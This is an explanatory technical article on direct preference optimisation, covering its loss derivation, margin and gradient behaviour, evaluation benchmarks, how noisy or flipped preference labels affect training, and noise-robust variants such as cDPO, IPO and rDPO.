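# Making direct preference optimisation robust to noisy and conflicting preference labels, and the use of per-example target margins

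## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another program marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and DPO adjusts the model so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure developers then used to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. DPO needs no separate model to score answers and no sampling of new text during training, and developers adopted it widely. However, it relies on the comparisons being correct, and some of them are wrong.

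### Preference pairs and the rewards behind them

Direct preference optimisation trains on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt x with two answers, one labelled chosen (y_w, the winner) and one labelled rejected (y_l, the loser). Rafailov and colleagues used, among other data, 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two answers and a note of which one a person preferred. Other pairs involve no human judge. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a second model, and took the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets of that time either used a single rater or published only the majority verdict. The training run therefore receives one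 bit per pair, with no record of how close the decision was.

Learning from such bits takes an assumption about where they come from. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

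P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and a 98% chance if they differ by 4. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on this. The model allows labels to go against the better answer sometimes, but only as chance variation around one reward that everybody shares.

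Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this model in a three-phase procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers. They then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, to give chosen answers higher rewards than rejected ones. In the last phase, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only accurate on text like its training data. The procedure works, but it takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

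### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as that last phase. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The aim is to find the π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers drawn from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over those same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separating.

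This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt the objective is the average, over answers from π, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and boosting each answer according to its reward:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be written in terms of π\* as −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective. Computing π\* directly is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.

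The trick in DPO is to read that equation backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels when we substitute the expression into it. We can then calculate the probability that y_w beats y_l from the probabilities that two language models give to the two answers. The model being trained takes the place of π\*, and we adjust it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation.

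Rafailov and colleagues call β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] the implicit reward of an answer. They also proved that for any reward function, there is a language model whose implicit reward matches it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

### The margin and the gradient weight

Most of what follows in this subject is easier to state in terms of one number per pair, the margin m. It is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer:

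m = β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(m), and training minimises its average over the dataset. At the first step the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, with β at 0.1, the log probability of the chosen answer has risen by 5 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 15. The margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is down to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the log probability of the chosen answer had *fallen* by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 30.

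How hard does each pair push on the model? The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). By the chain rule, a training step moves the model in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The bracket is the change of parameters that raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, and it varies with the margin like this:

| Margin m | Probability the model gives to the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
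|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair that the model already ranks as labelled, by a large margin, has little effect on training. A misranked pair, which has a negative margin, gets nearly full weight. A pair at −4 gets about 55 times the weight of a pair at +4. This is desirable when the labels are correct, because training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. The weighting also keeps training stable. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting, the resulting model summarised forum posts by repeating the word "when".

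But a margin can be negative either because the model has not yet learned the preference in the label, or because it has learned the correct preference from other pairs and the label is wrong. The loss does not distinguish these cases and gives both the same near-maximal weight. A reversed label therefore does more damage the better the model has learned the correct preference, and it keeps pushing the model toward the wrong answer until the model fits the label or training ends. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) traces the problem to the assumption, made at the start of the derivation, that the observed labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

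### What β does

In theory β has one job. As it goes to zero, the ideal model π\* puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward; as it goes to infinity, π\* becomes the reference model. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal model takes the reference model's odds between the two answers and multiplies them by

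(α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

With 90% of raters in favour, that factor is 9 at β = 1, 81 at β = 0.5, and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments (for summarisation they used 0.5). The last figure looks extreme, but it amounts to 22 units of log probability, or roughly a tenth of a unit per word over a 200-word answer. The case α = 1 is more troubling because the factor is infinite. In a dataset with one vote per pair, every pair appears to have α = 1, although one vote in favour is very different from unanimity. The loss for an individual pair therefore never reaches a minimum.

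DPO constrains how far the model moves from the reference model implicitly, through its use of π_ref, rather than with a separate penalty term (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). In theory, a smaller β allows a larger move, but β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β shrinks every training step. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the result on a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. Divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) when β was 0.002. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the model barely moved.

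These values of β are far below the usual 0.1, and AdamW, the optimiser most people use, rescales its steps and hides part of the effect. So the textbook rule that a smaller β lets the same preference move the model further holds at the optimum, but only sometimes in a given run. Kruzhilov also found that two runs with different β and learning rates had almost identical loss curves, even though one had moved about three times as far from the reference model and their scores on a standard benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. This finding matters more for comparing methods, because many of the repairs for noisy labels also change the size of the gradient. Unless the experimenter retunes the learning rate and β for plain DPO as well, a gain from such a repair may come only from a better step size.

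### How researchers measure the results

Most papers on DPO and its variants report win rates decided by an AI judge, most commonly from AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

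The judge is biased towards long answers, which badly distorts the raw win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. Under the same two instructions, this rate moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%. It also matches human preferences more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, against 0.94 for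 the raw rate.

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, many of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered them from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In the version most DPO papers use, the judge marks each answer from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

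MT-Bench is too coarse for most of the comparisons in this field. When Meng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after training with nine different methods, the MT-Bench scores all fell between 6.2 and 6.6, while length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 17.1% to 32.1% (DPO reached 26.8%). However, AlpacaEval 2 scores can overstate how highly people rate a model. Their best model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, but ranked 25th in the human votes on Chatbot Arena.

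IFEval scores models without a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts containing instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The score is the share of instructions that the model obeys. This measure is objective but narrow, because a dull or false answer of the right length passes.

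The last common measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, which the model did not see in training. This can mean either reward accuracy or ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the share where the trained model gives the chosen answer the higher probability, with no reference model in the comparison. If the reference model strongly favoured the rejected answer, a pair can have a positive margin even though the trained model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. In 2024 Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% for a range of well-known preference-trained models. They also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, but stop rising together once the model has moved far from its reference.

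Reward accuracy tends to be modest too. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, reports 55.4% for the implicit reward of a DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 70.0% for the best dedicated reward model of that size, but the two models learned from different data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of reward on the same pairs from the same starting models. The implicit reward depended more on an answer's exact wording than the dedicated reward model did and lost accuracy on paraphrased or translated answers, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

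Accuracy on held-out pairs is also a less reliable measure when the labels may be wrong, because the held-out labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. If one in ten held-out labels is reversed, a model that orders every pair correctly scores 90%, and a model that has learned the labellers' habitual mistakes can score higher.

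## Wrong, near-arbitrary and contested labels, and what they do to DPO

Some bad labels average out over a large dataset and others do not, so their source matters. An annotator may click the wrong button, guess between two equally good answers, or favour long answers out of habit. Someone may corrupt the labels on purpose. Annotators may also want different things. The dataset records only which answer won, so all of these cases look the same in it.

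### Where bad labels come from

The simplest case is the random flip, such as a misclick. Every label has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being the reverse of the true preference, regardless of the prompt or how far apart the two answers are. Much of the theory assumes random flips because they keep the mathematics easy.

Annotators err more on near ties, pairs whose answers are so close in quality that the label is close to arbitrary. A common model has the annotator choose the better answer with probability σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/T), where T is a temperature. Setting T to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a very large T makes every label nearly random. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how errors cluster in a related task, sorting texts into categories. Thirteen language models matched a third human coder about 89% of the time on texts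 where two other coders agreed, but only 66% of the time where those two disagreed.

Annotators can also share a bias. If they all slightly overvalue long answers, they mislabel the same pairs in the same direction, and collecting more votes does not help. Labels from language models are especially prone to this. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a pipeline for generating preference data automatically, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, while human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. The models may be more accurate, or they may make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text.

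An attacker will reverse labels on the pairs where doing so causes the most damage. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, expect deliberate flips to do more harm than their theory of random flips predicts, because the analysis must assume the worst possible arrangement of bad labels. They do not prove a bound for this case.

Preferences can also conflict without anyone making a mistake. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement between annotators to legitimate differences in values. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the point to experts and treats their disagreements as something to study rather than remove. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each annotator's vote. HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset, at first gave only the mean score from five annotators, so users couldn't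 tell whether the annotators had all given middling scores or had disagreed sharply.

### What agreement between annotators implies

The usual evidence for noisy labels is that annotators often disagree. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares human annotators, two language models and the original labels on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which the paper interprets as 25% to 45% noise. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's dialogues. Agreement was higher in *TaP*, at nearly 80%, but its annotators could also declare a tie.

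Subtracting agreement from 100%, as Liang and colleagues roughly do, gives the flip rate if one of the two annotators is always right. Usually both make mistakes. Suppose that every pair has one true order, and that two annotators each reverse it with probability ε, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so

probability of disagreement = 2ε(1 − ε)

Agreement of 76% then implies a flip rate of about 14%, and agreement of 57% implies about 31%. These rates are well below 25% and 45% respectively.

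But this calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose instead that annotators are always right on clear pairs and toss a coin on ties. If 48% of the pairs are ties, two annotators disagree on half of those, or 24% of the dataset. Each annotator also picks the slightly worse answer on half of the ties, so the flip rate is 24% too, and simple subtraction gives the right answer. As long as both annotators face the same odds of error on a given pair, and those odds never exceed 50%, the average flip rate must lie between the two extremes:

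| Agreement | Flip rate if errors are spread evenly | Flip rate if errors occur only on ties |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 20% |
| 76% | 14% | 24% |
| 63% | 25% | 37% |
| 57% | 31% | 43% |

So the reading by Liang and colleagues is close to the maximum possible. That maximum requires every wrong label to be on a pair where it hardly matters which answer is preferred.

Both columns assume that labelling errors are independent and that a true order exists. A shared bias raises agreement without making the labels better, so the real flip rate could be higher than the table suggests. Real differences in preference lower agreement even when nobody makes a mistake, so the real flip rate could also be lower. For example, if 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time.

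Checking labels against more careful judgements helps to separate mistakes from differences in taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test on pairs that people had already verified. Human annotators without tools matched the verified labels on 81% and 76% of pairs in the two groups tested, while language models given human guidance and relevant examples matched them on 93% and 84%. This suggests that many of the annotators' disagreements with the verified labels were mistakes that better tools could have prevented, though the models also disagreed with some of the labels.

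### Why the data do not reveal the flip rate

It would be convenient to estimate ε from the preference pairs themselves. The obstacle is that flips look like weaker preferences. If a share p of careful annotators would choose the first answer, flips change the share who appear to choose it to

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.82. A dataset with no flips and a true preference of 82% would look the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flips shrink the reward gap from 2.2 to 1.5.

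Richer data could be used to estimate ε, the rate of flipped labels. If a thousand people voted on a pair with an obvious winner and a hundred of them chose the loser, ε would be about 10%. Chains of comparisons would also help. In the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 4, and flips would shrink the measured gap between A and C proportionally more than the other two. But a typical DPO dataset has one vote per pair and often only one pair per prompt, so developers have to estimate ε from another source or tune it.

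The Bradley-Terry model already predicts that some labels will favour the worse answer, so calling all such labels "noise" is also a problem. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences, treated its scores as the truth, and generated labels at different temperatures T. On TL;DR, 20% of labels contradicted the reward model at T = 0.9 and 25% at T = 1.25. On Anthropic's dialogues, the figure was 25% at T = 0.75 and 30% at T = 1.06. At T = 1 the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a dataset that fits DPO's assumptions can have more than a fifth of its labels pointing to the worse answer. These labels need no correction, because DPO learns from them that the gap between two answers is small.

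Random flips on top of this do distort what DPO learns, even with unlimited data. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, a 60% preference becomes 58%, which shrinks the implied reward gap by about 20%, and a 99% preference becomes 89%, which shrinks it by 54%. The better answer still gets the higher implied reward as long as ε is below one half, but strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones. Changing β cannot undo this, because β rescales all the gaps by the same factor.

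### How much flipped labels hurt

Gao and colleagues used a reward model to define the true order of the answers, so they could control the noise precisely. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model, paired them, and labelled the pairs with one of three types of noise: random flips, the temperature model above, or random errors added to the reward scores. They then trained the model with DPO and measured how often its answers scored higher than those of the starting model. They ran each experiment with five to ten random seeds.

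Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but with completely random labels the model did slightly worse than before training.

The three types of noise did about equal harm at the same rate. This is surprising, since errors on near ties ought to matter less. The harm may have been similar because the win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one. Dropping pairs with a small reward gap helped against the temperature noise and the scoring errors, but not against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Raising β did not help in general.

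Two other groups reversed labels in existing human datasets. Liang and colleagues, who were testing a noise-tolerant loss called ROPO, trained a 6-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues. A language model judged the results against the starting model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, ran a similar test on the Anthropic data for their own method, Dr. DPO, and also measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs. These are their results for plain DPO:

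| Labels reversed | Win rate, TL;DR (Liang) | Win rate, Anthropic (Liang) | Reward accuracy, Anthropic (Wu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2% | 58.3% | 63.6% |
| 10% | 58.6% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 30% | 50.7% | 60.9% | 58.5% |
| 40% | 46.7% | 59.2% | 55.2% |

On TL;DR, reversing a tenth of the labels removed most of DPO's advantage over the starting model. On Anthropic's dialogues, the win rate barely changed, and it rose at 10% reversal, probably by chance. Liang and colleagues suggest that the starting model had already learned from the preferred answers in that dataset, which left less to gain. However, Wu and colleagues, using the same data and a model of the same size, found that the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers fell from 54.4% to 49.0% when they reversed 40% of the labels.

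The "0% reversed" labels may already contain errors. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 40% would leave 45% wrong, rather than 65%, because some reversals would correct existing errors. The held-out labels are noisy too, which shrinks differences in measured accuracy. If 25% of the held-out labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors, the measured fall from 63.6% to 55.2% corresponds to a fall in true accuracy from about 77% to about 60%, which is twice as large.

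### Why the damage accelerates

Im and Li explain why moderate noise does little harm and heavy noise does a lot. If labels are flipped at random at a rate ε, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of reversed ones by 1 − 2ε. To keep this remaining signal equally visible above random variation, the number of pairs must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². A dataset that is comfortably large at 20% noise can therefore be far too small at 45%. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as much data, 25% requires 4 times, 40% requires 25 times and 45% requires 100 times.

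Their theorem covers a simplified setting in which the model chooses between two one-word answers and training stops after a limited number of steps. It also assumes that the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer. When the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays close to zero until ε gets near one half, but it starts rising at a smaller ε when they overlap.

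Im and Li tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with datasets about a model's attitudes, averaging over 10 runs. The clusters for one attitude, a willingness to make certain kinds of trades, were more than three times as far apart as those for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the trades dataset held until a higher flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the same model, with better-separated clusters, was more robust on both datasets, and a 3-billion-parameter model was less robust. The same flip rate can therefore be harmless on one dataset and serious on another, which may partly explain why the TL;DR and Anthropic results differ. The decisions in these datasets are much easier than choosing between two long answers, so the exact thresholds should not carry over to that task.

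Galatolo and Beloucif more recently tested DPO on labels whose errors are not random. They trained a small classifier on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and ran DPO on those labels. On Anthropic's dialogues, the classifier matched only 57% to 62% of the recorded labels. Across five models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, DPO on the classifier's labels still won or tied 70% to 81% of comparisons with the starting model. It won or tied only 33% to 39% of comparisons with DPO on the original labels. Switching to classifier labels hurt DPO more than it hurt the three other loss functions in the study.

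They treat the 63% agreement between annotators as roughly the best score a labeller could get on this data, which seems too pessimistic. If annotators err evenly and independently, 63% agreement means that 25% of the recorded labels are wrong, and a perfect labeller would match the other 75%. By the same reasoning, 64% to 74% of the classifier's labels may have been correct, giving a flip rate of 26% to 36%. Gao and colleagues also found that training helps in this range. This estimate assumes that the classifier did not learn the annotators' biases, but it may well have.

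### Flips give the margin a resting point

Flipped labels also change how far DPO tries to move the model. With clean labels that all agree, the loss for a pair has no minimum. Now suppose that a fraction ε of the labels on pairs of this kind point the wrong way. If m is the margin measured in the true direction, the average loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The correct labels push the margin up with strength (1 − ε)σ(−m), and the reversed labels push it down with strength εσ(m). As m grows, the first push weakens and the second strengthens. They balance when σ(m) = 1 − ε, that is, when the probability the model gives to the true order equals the share of labels that support it. Solving for m gives

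m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

Below this value the net push is upwards and above it downwards, so the margin settles there. Dividing by β converts it to log-probability units, in which the chosen answer's gain over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, comes to rest at

(1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε)

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives and tests this result. In the theory, the margin grows without limit when the flip rate ε is 0, in proportion to the logarithm of training time, but any positive flip rate gives it a finite limit.

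For the main test they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. This suits the theory, because a correct solution really is always better. With β at 0.1, the formula gives margins far smaller than the observed ones. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced β with a fitted value, β/4.4, to account for the way training on one pair affects others. They fitted this constant to the run without flips and then kept it fixed:

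| Flip rate ε | Resting margin in theory, β = 0.1 | With the fitted constant | Observed final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 1041 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The match is good for a theory with one adjustable number. Without using that number, the theory predicts that going from 5% to 20% flipped labels should reduce the margin by 53%. The observed reduction was 44%.

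The contrast with clean labels is less certain than it looks. When Xu and colleagues repeated clean training with four random seeds, the margins after 1,000 steps were 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. The lowest is not far above the 114 at 5% flips. Larger runs on three sets of mathematics and programming problems give stronger evidence for the contrast. Clean margins there ranged from 160 to 465, but with 10% flips they all ended between 41 and 46, as expected if the resting point depends on ε and β but not on the task. The margins with 10% flips were also about twice the theoretical 22, rather than 4.4 times. In another experiment, using SimPO with softened labels on a general preference dataset, margins were more than 20 times the theoretical values. The formula predicts which of two flip rates will give the larger margin, but does not yet predict the size of either.

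A limit on the margin is not harmful in itself, and Xu and colleagues describe noise as a form of implicit regularisation. Such a limit is consistent with what Wu and colleagues saw when they trained a small model to write positive film reviews. With 10% or 30% of labels reversed, the model moved away from its reference more slowly. With 40% reversed, lowering β, which allows a larger move, did not restore the performance the model reached with clean labels, so slower movement was not the only effect of the noise.

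The resting point also depends on similar pairs having a mix of correct and reversed labels. In most datasets each pair has a single label, which a large model can memorise if trained for long enough. If the model can tell a flipped pair apart from all the others, no correct labels counteract the flipped one, so the pair's margin can keep growing in the wrong direction.

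## Losses that build in a rate of flipped labels

Developers can build an allowance for wrong labels into the loss by choosing a single flip rate ε before training and treating every pair's label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Of the two best-known losses of this kind, conservative DPO makes the model less confident in every label, while robust DPO makes it more confident to make up for the confidence that flipped labels take away.

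### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. cDPO uses label smoothing, an older classification technique that replaces hard labels with soft ones. If the assumed rate of flipped labels, ε, is 0.1, the model trains on each pair as if 90% of people had picked the chosen answer and 10% the rejected one.

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the reversed label is L(−m), and

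cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, this simplifies to L(m) + εm. In other words, cDPO is DPO with a small charge on the margin. The charge lowers the gradient weight from σ(−m) to

σ(−m) − ε

This weight reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε = 0.1. Above that value the weight is negative, and training reduces the margin. Plain DPO settles at the same value when a fraction ε of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, but cDPO sets this target for each individual pair, including pairs the model could memorise. The margin of a memorised flipped pair therefore stops at 2.2 in the wrong direction instead of growing throughout training.

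However, cDPO does not correct for flips. Its loss equals the average DPO loss after flipping each label with probability ε, so if the labels already contain flips, smoothing adds to their effect. In the earlier example, a 10% flip rate lowers a 90% preference to 82%. With enough such pairs, plain DPO learns this 82%, and cDPO with ε = 0.1 learns 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.82, or about 76%. cDPO therefore limits the damage from memorising a wrong label, but moves the average learned preference further from the true one.

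Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show how cDPO relates to a more direct loss. If labels flip at rate ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The cDPO loss is minus the weighted average of the two logarithms, so by Jensen's inequality it is never smaller than the exact loss. But the two losses weight misranked pairs very differently. At ε = 0.1 and m = −4, the weight is 0.88 under cDPO and 0.12 under the exact loss, because a flip is then the more likely explanation for the label. With unlimited data, the exact loss would also recover the true 90% in the example above. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average of either loss under flips differs from the clean DPO loss. This matters less than it seems for the exact loss, because its minimum is still in the right place.

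In practice cDPO is the easier one to use. It is a single setting in TRL, a popular training library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes it as a tweak for labels that are "noisy with some probability".

### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived a finite target to address overfitting, without assuming any flips. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the log odds that an answer wins, log(p/(1 − p)), minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The log odds are infinite when every recorded vote on a pair agrees, so no value of β can keep the model close to the reference. They add that a separate reward model gives some protection, because developers regularise it and it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit unanimous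 labels. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability p itself, which can't exceed 1. This leads to a squared loss. If β stands for IPO's own regularisation setting, which they call τ, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

IPO loss = (m − ½)²

Every pair then has a target margin of ½, or 1/(2β) in units of log probability. If a reference model gives two answers 50% each and everybody prefers the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer 100% whatever β is. IPO's optimum gives it 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β still controls how far the model moves from the reference. The paper tested IPO only on choices among three or four abstract options, without a language model.

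Xu and colleagues have since checked the target on language models. With β = 0.1 the target is 5 units of log probability, and four training runs with different random seeds ended with margins between 4.9 and 7.1, far closer together than the plain DPO runs described earlier. The match was looser across five values of the setting, with observed margins differing from their targets by 33% on average.

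Flips also affect IPO more simply than DPO. A squared loss is minimised at the average of its targets, so if a fraction ε of labels are flipped, the target falls from ½ to (1 − 2ε)/2, as Xu and colleagues derive. Weak and strong preferences shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. A developer who knew the flip rate could therefore undo its average effect on IPO by multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, whereas no change to β can undo the effect on DPO.

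IPO's drawback is that it gives outliers a lot of weight. Its push on a pair is proportional to the pair's distance from the target, so a pair at m = −4 gets nine times the weight of a pair at 0. Under DPO it gets only about twice the weight, and IPO's weight has no upper limit, while DPO's never exceeds 1. IPO therefore pushes hardest toward a label when the model strongly favours the other response, even if the evidence supports that preference. IPO's small target should keep most margins close to zero and make such extreme cases rarer, but they can still occur, especially when the flipped label contradicts many others.

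### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built robust DPO (rDPO) so that its average loss on flipped labels would equal the DPO loss on clean ones. The formula is close to that of cDPO, but it subtracts the reversed-label term instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The proof takes a few lines. For a given pair, let A be the DPO loss for the true order and B the DPO loss for the reverse order. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is right, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)A − εB]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, A and B swap places, and the loss is [(1 − ε)B − εA]/(1 − 2ε). Weighting each case by its probability gives

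[(1 − ε)²A − ε(1 − ε)B + ε(1 − ε)B − ε²A] / (1 − 2ε)

The two B terms cancel, and because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, only A, the clean loss, remains. Statisticians call a loss with this property unbiased.

A second way to write the loss makes the mechanism clearer. Using L(−m) = L(m) + m again, the rDPO loss is L(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] m. Flips add a charge of εm to the average DPO loss, and rDPO gives every pair a bonus for its margin that, averaged over correct and flipped labels, pays back exactly εm. The gradient weight becomes

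σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Here are the weights at ε = 0.1. The scale of the IPO column is arbitrary, so only the ratios within it matter.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | −7 |

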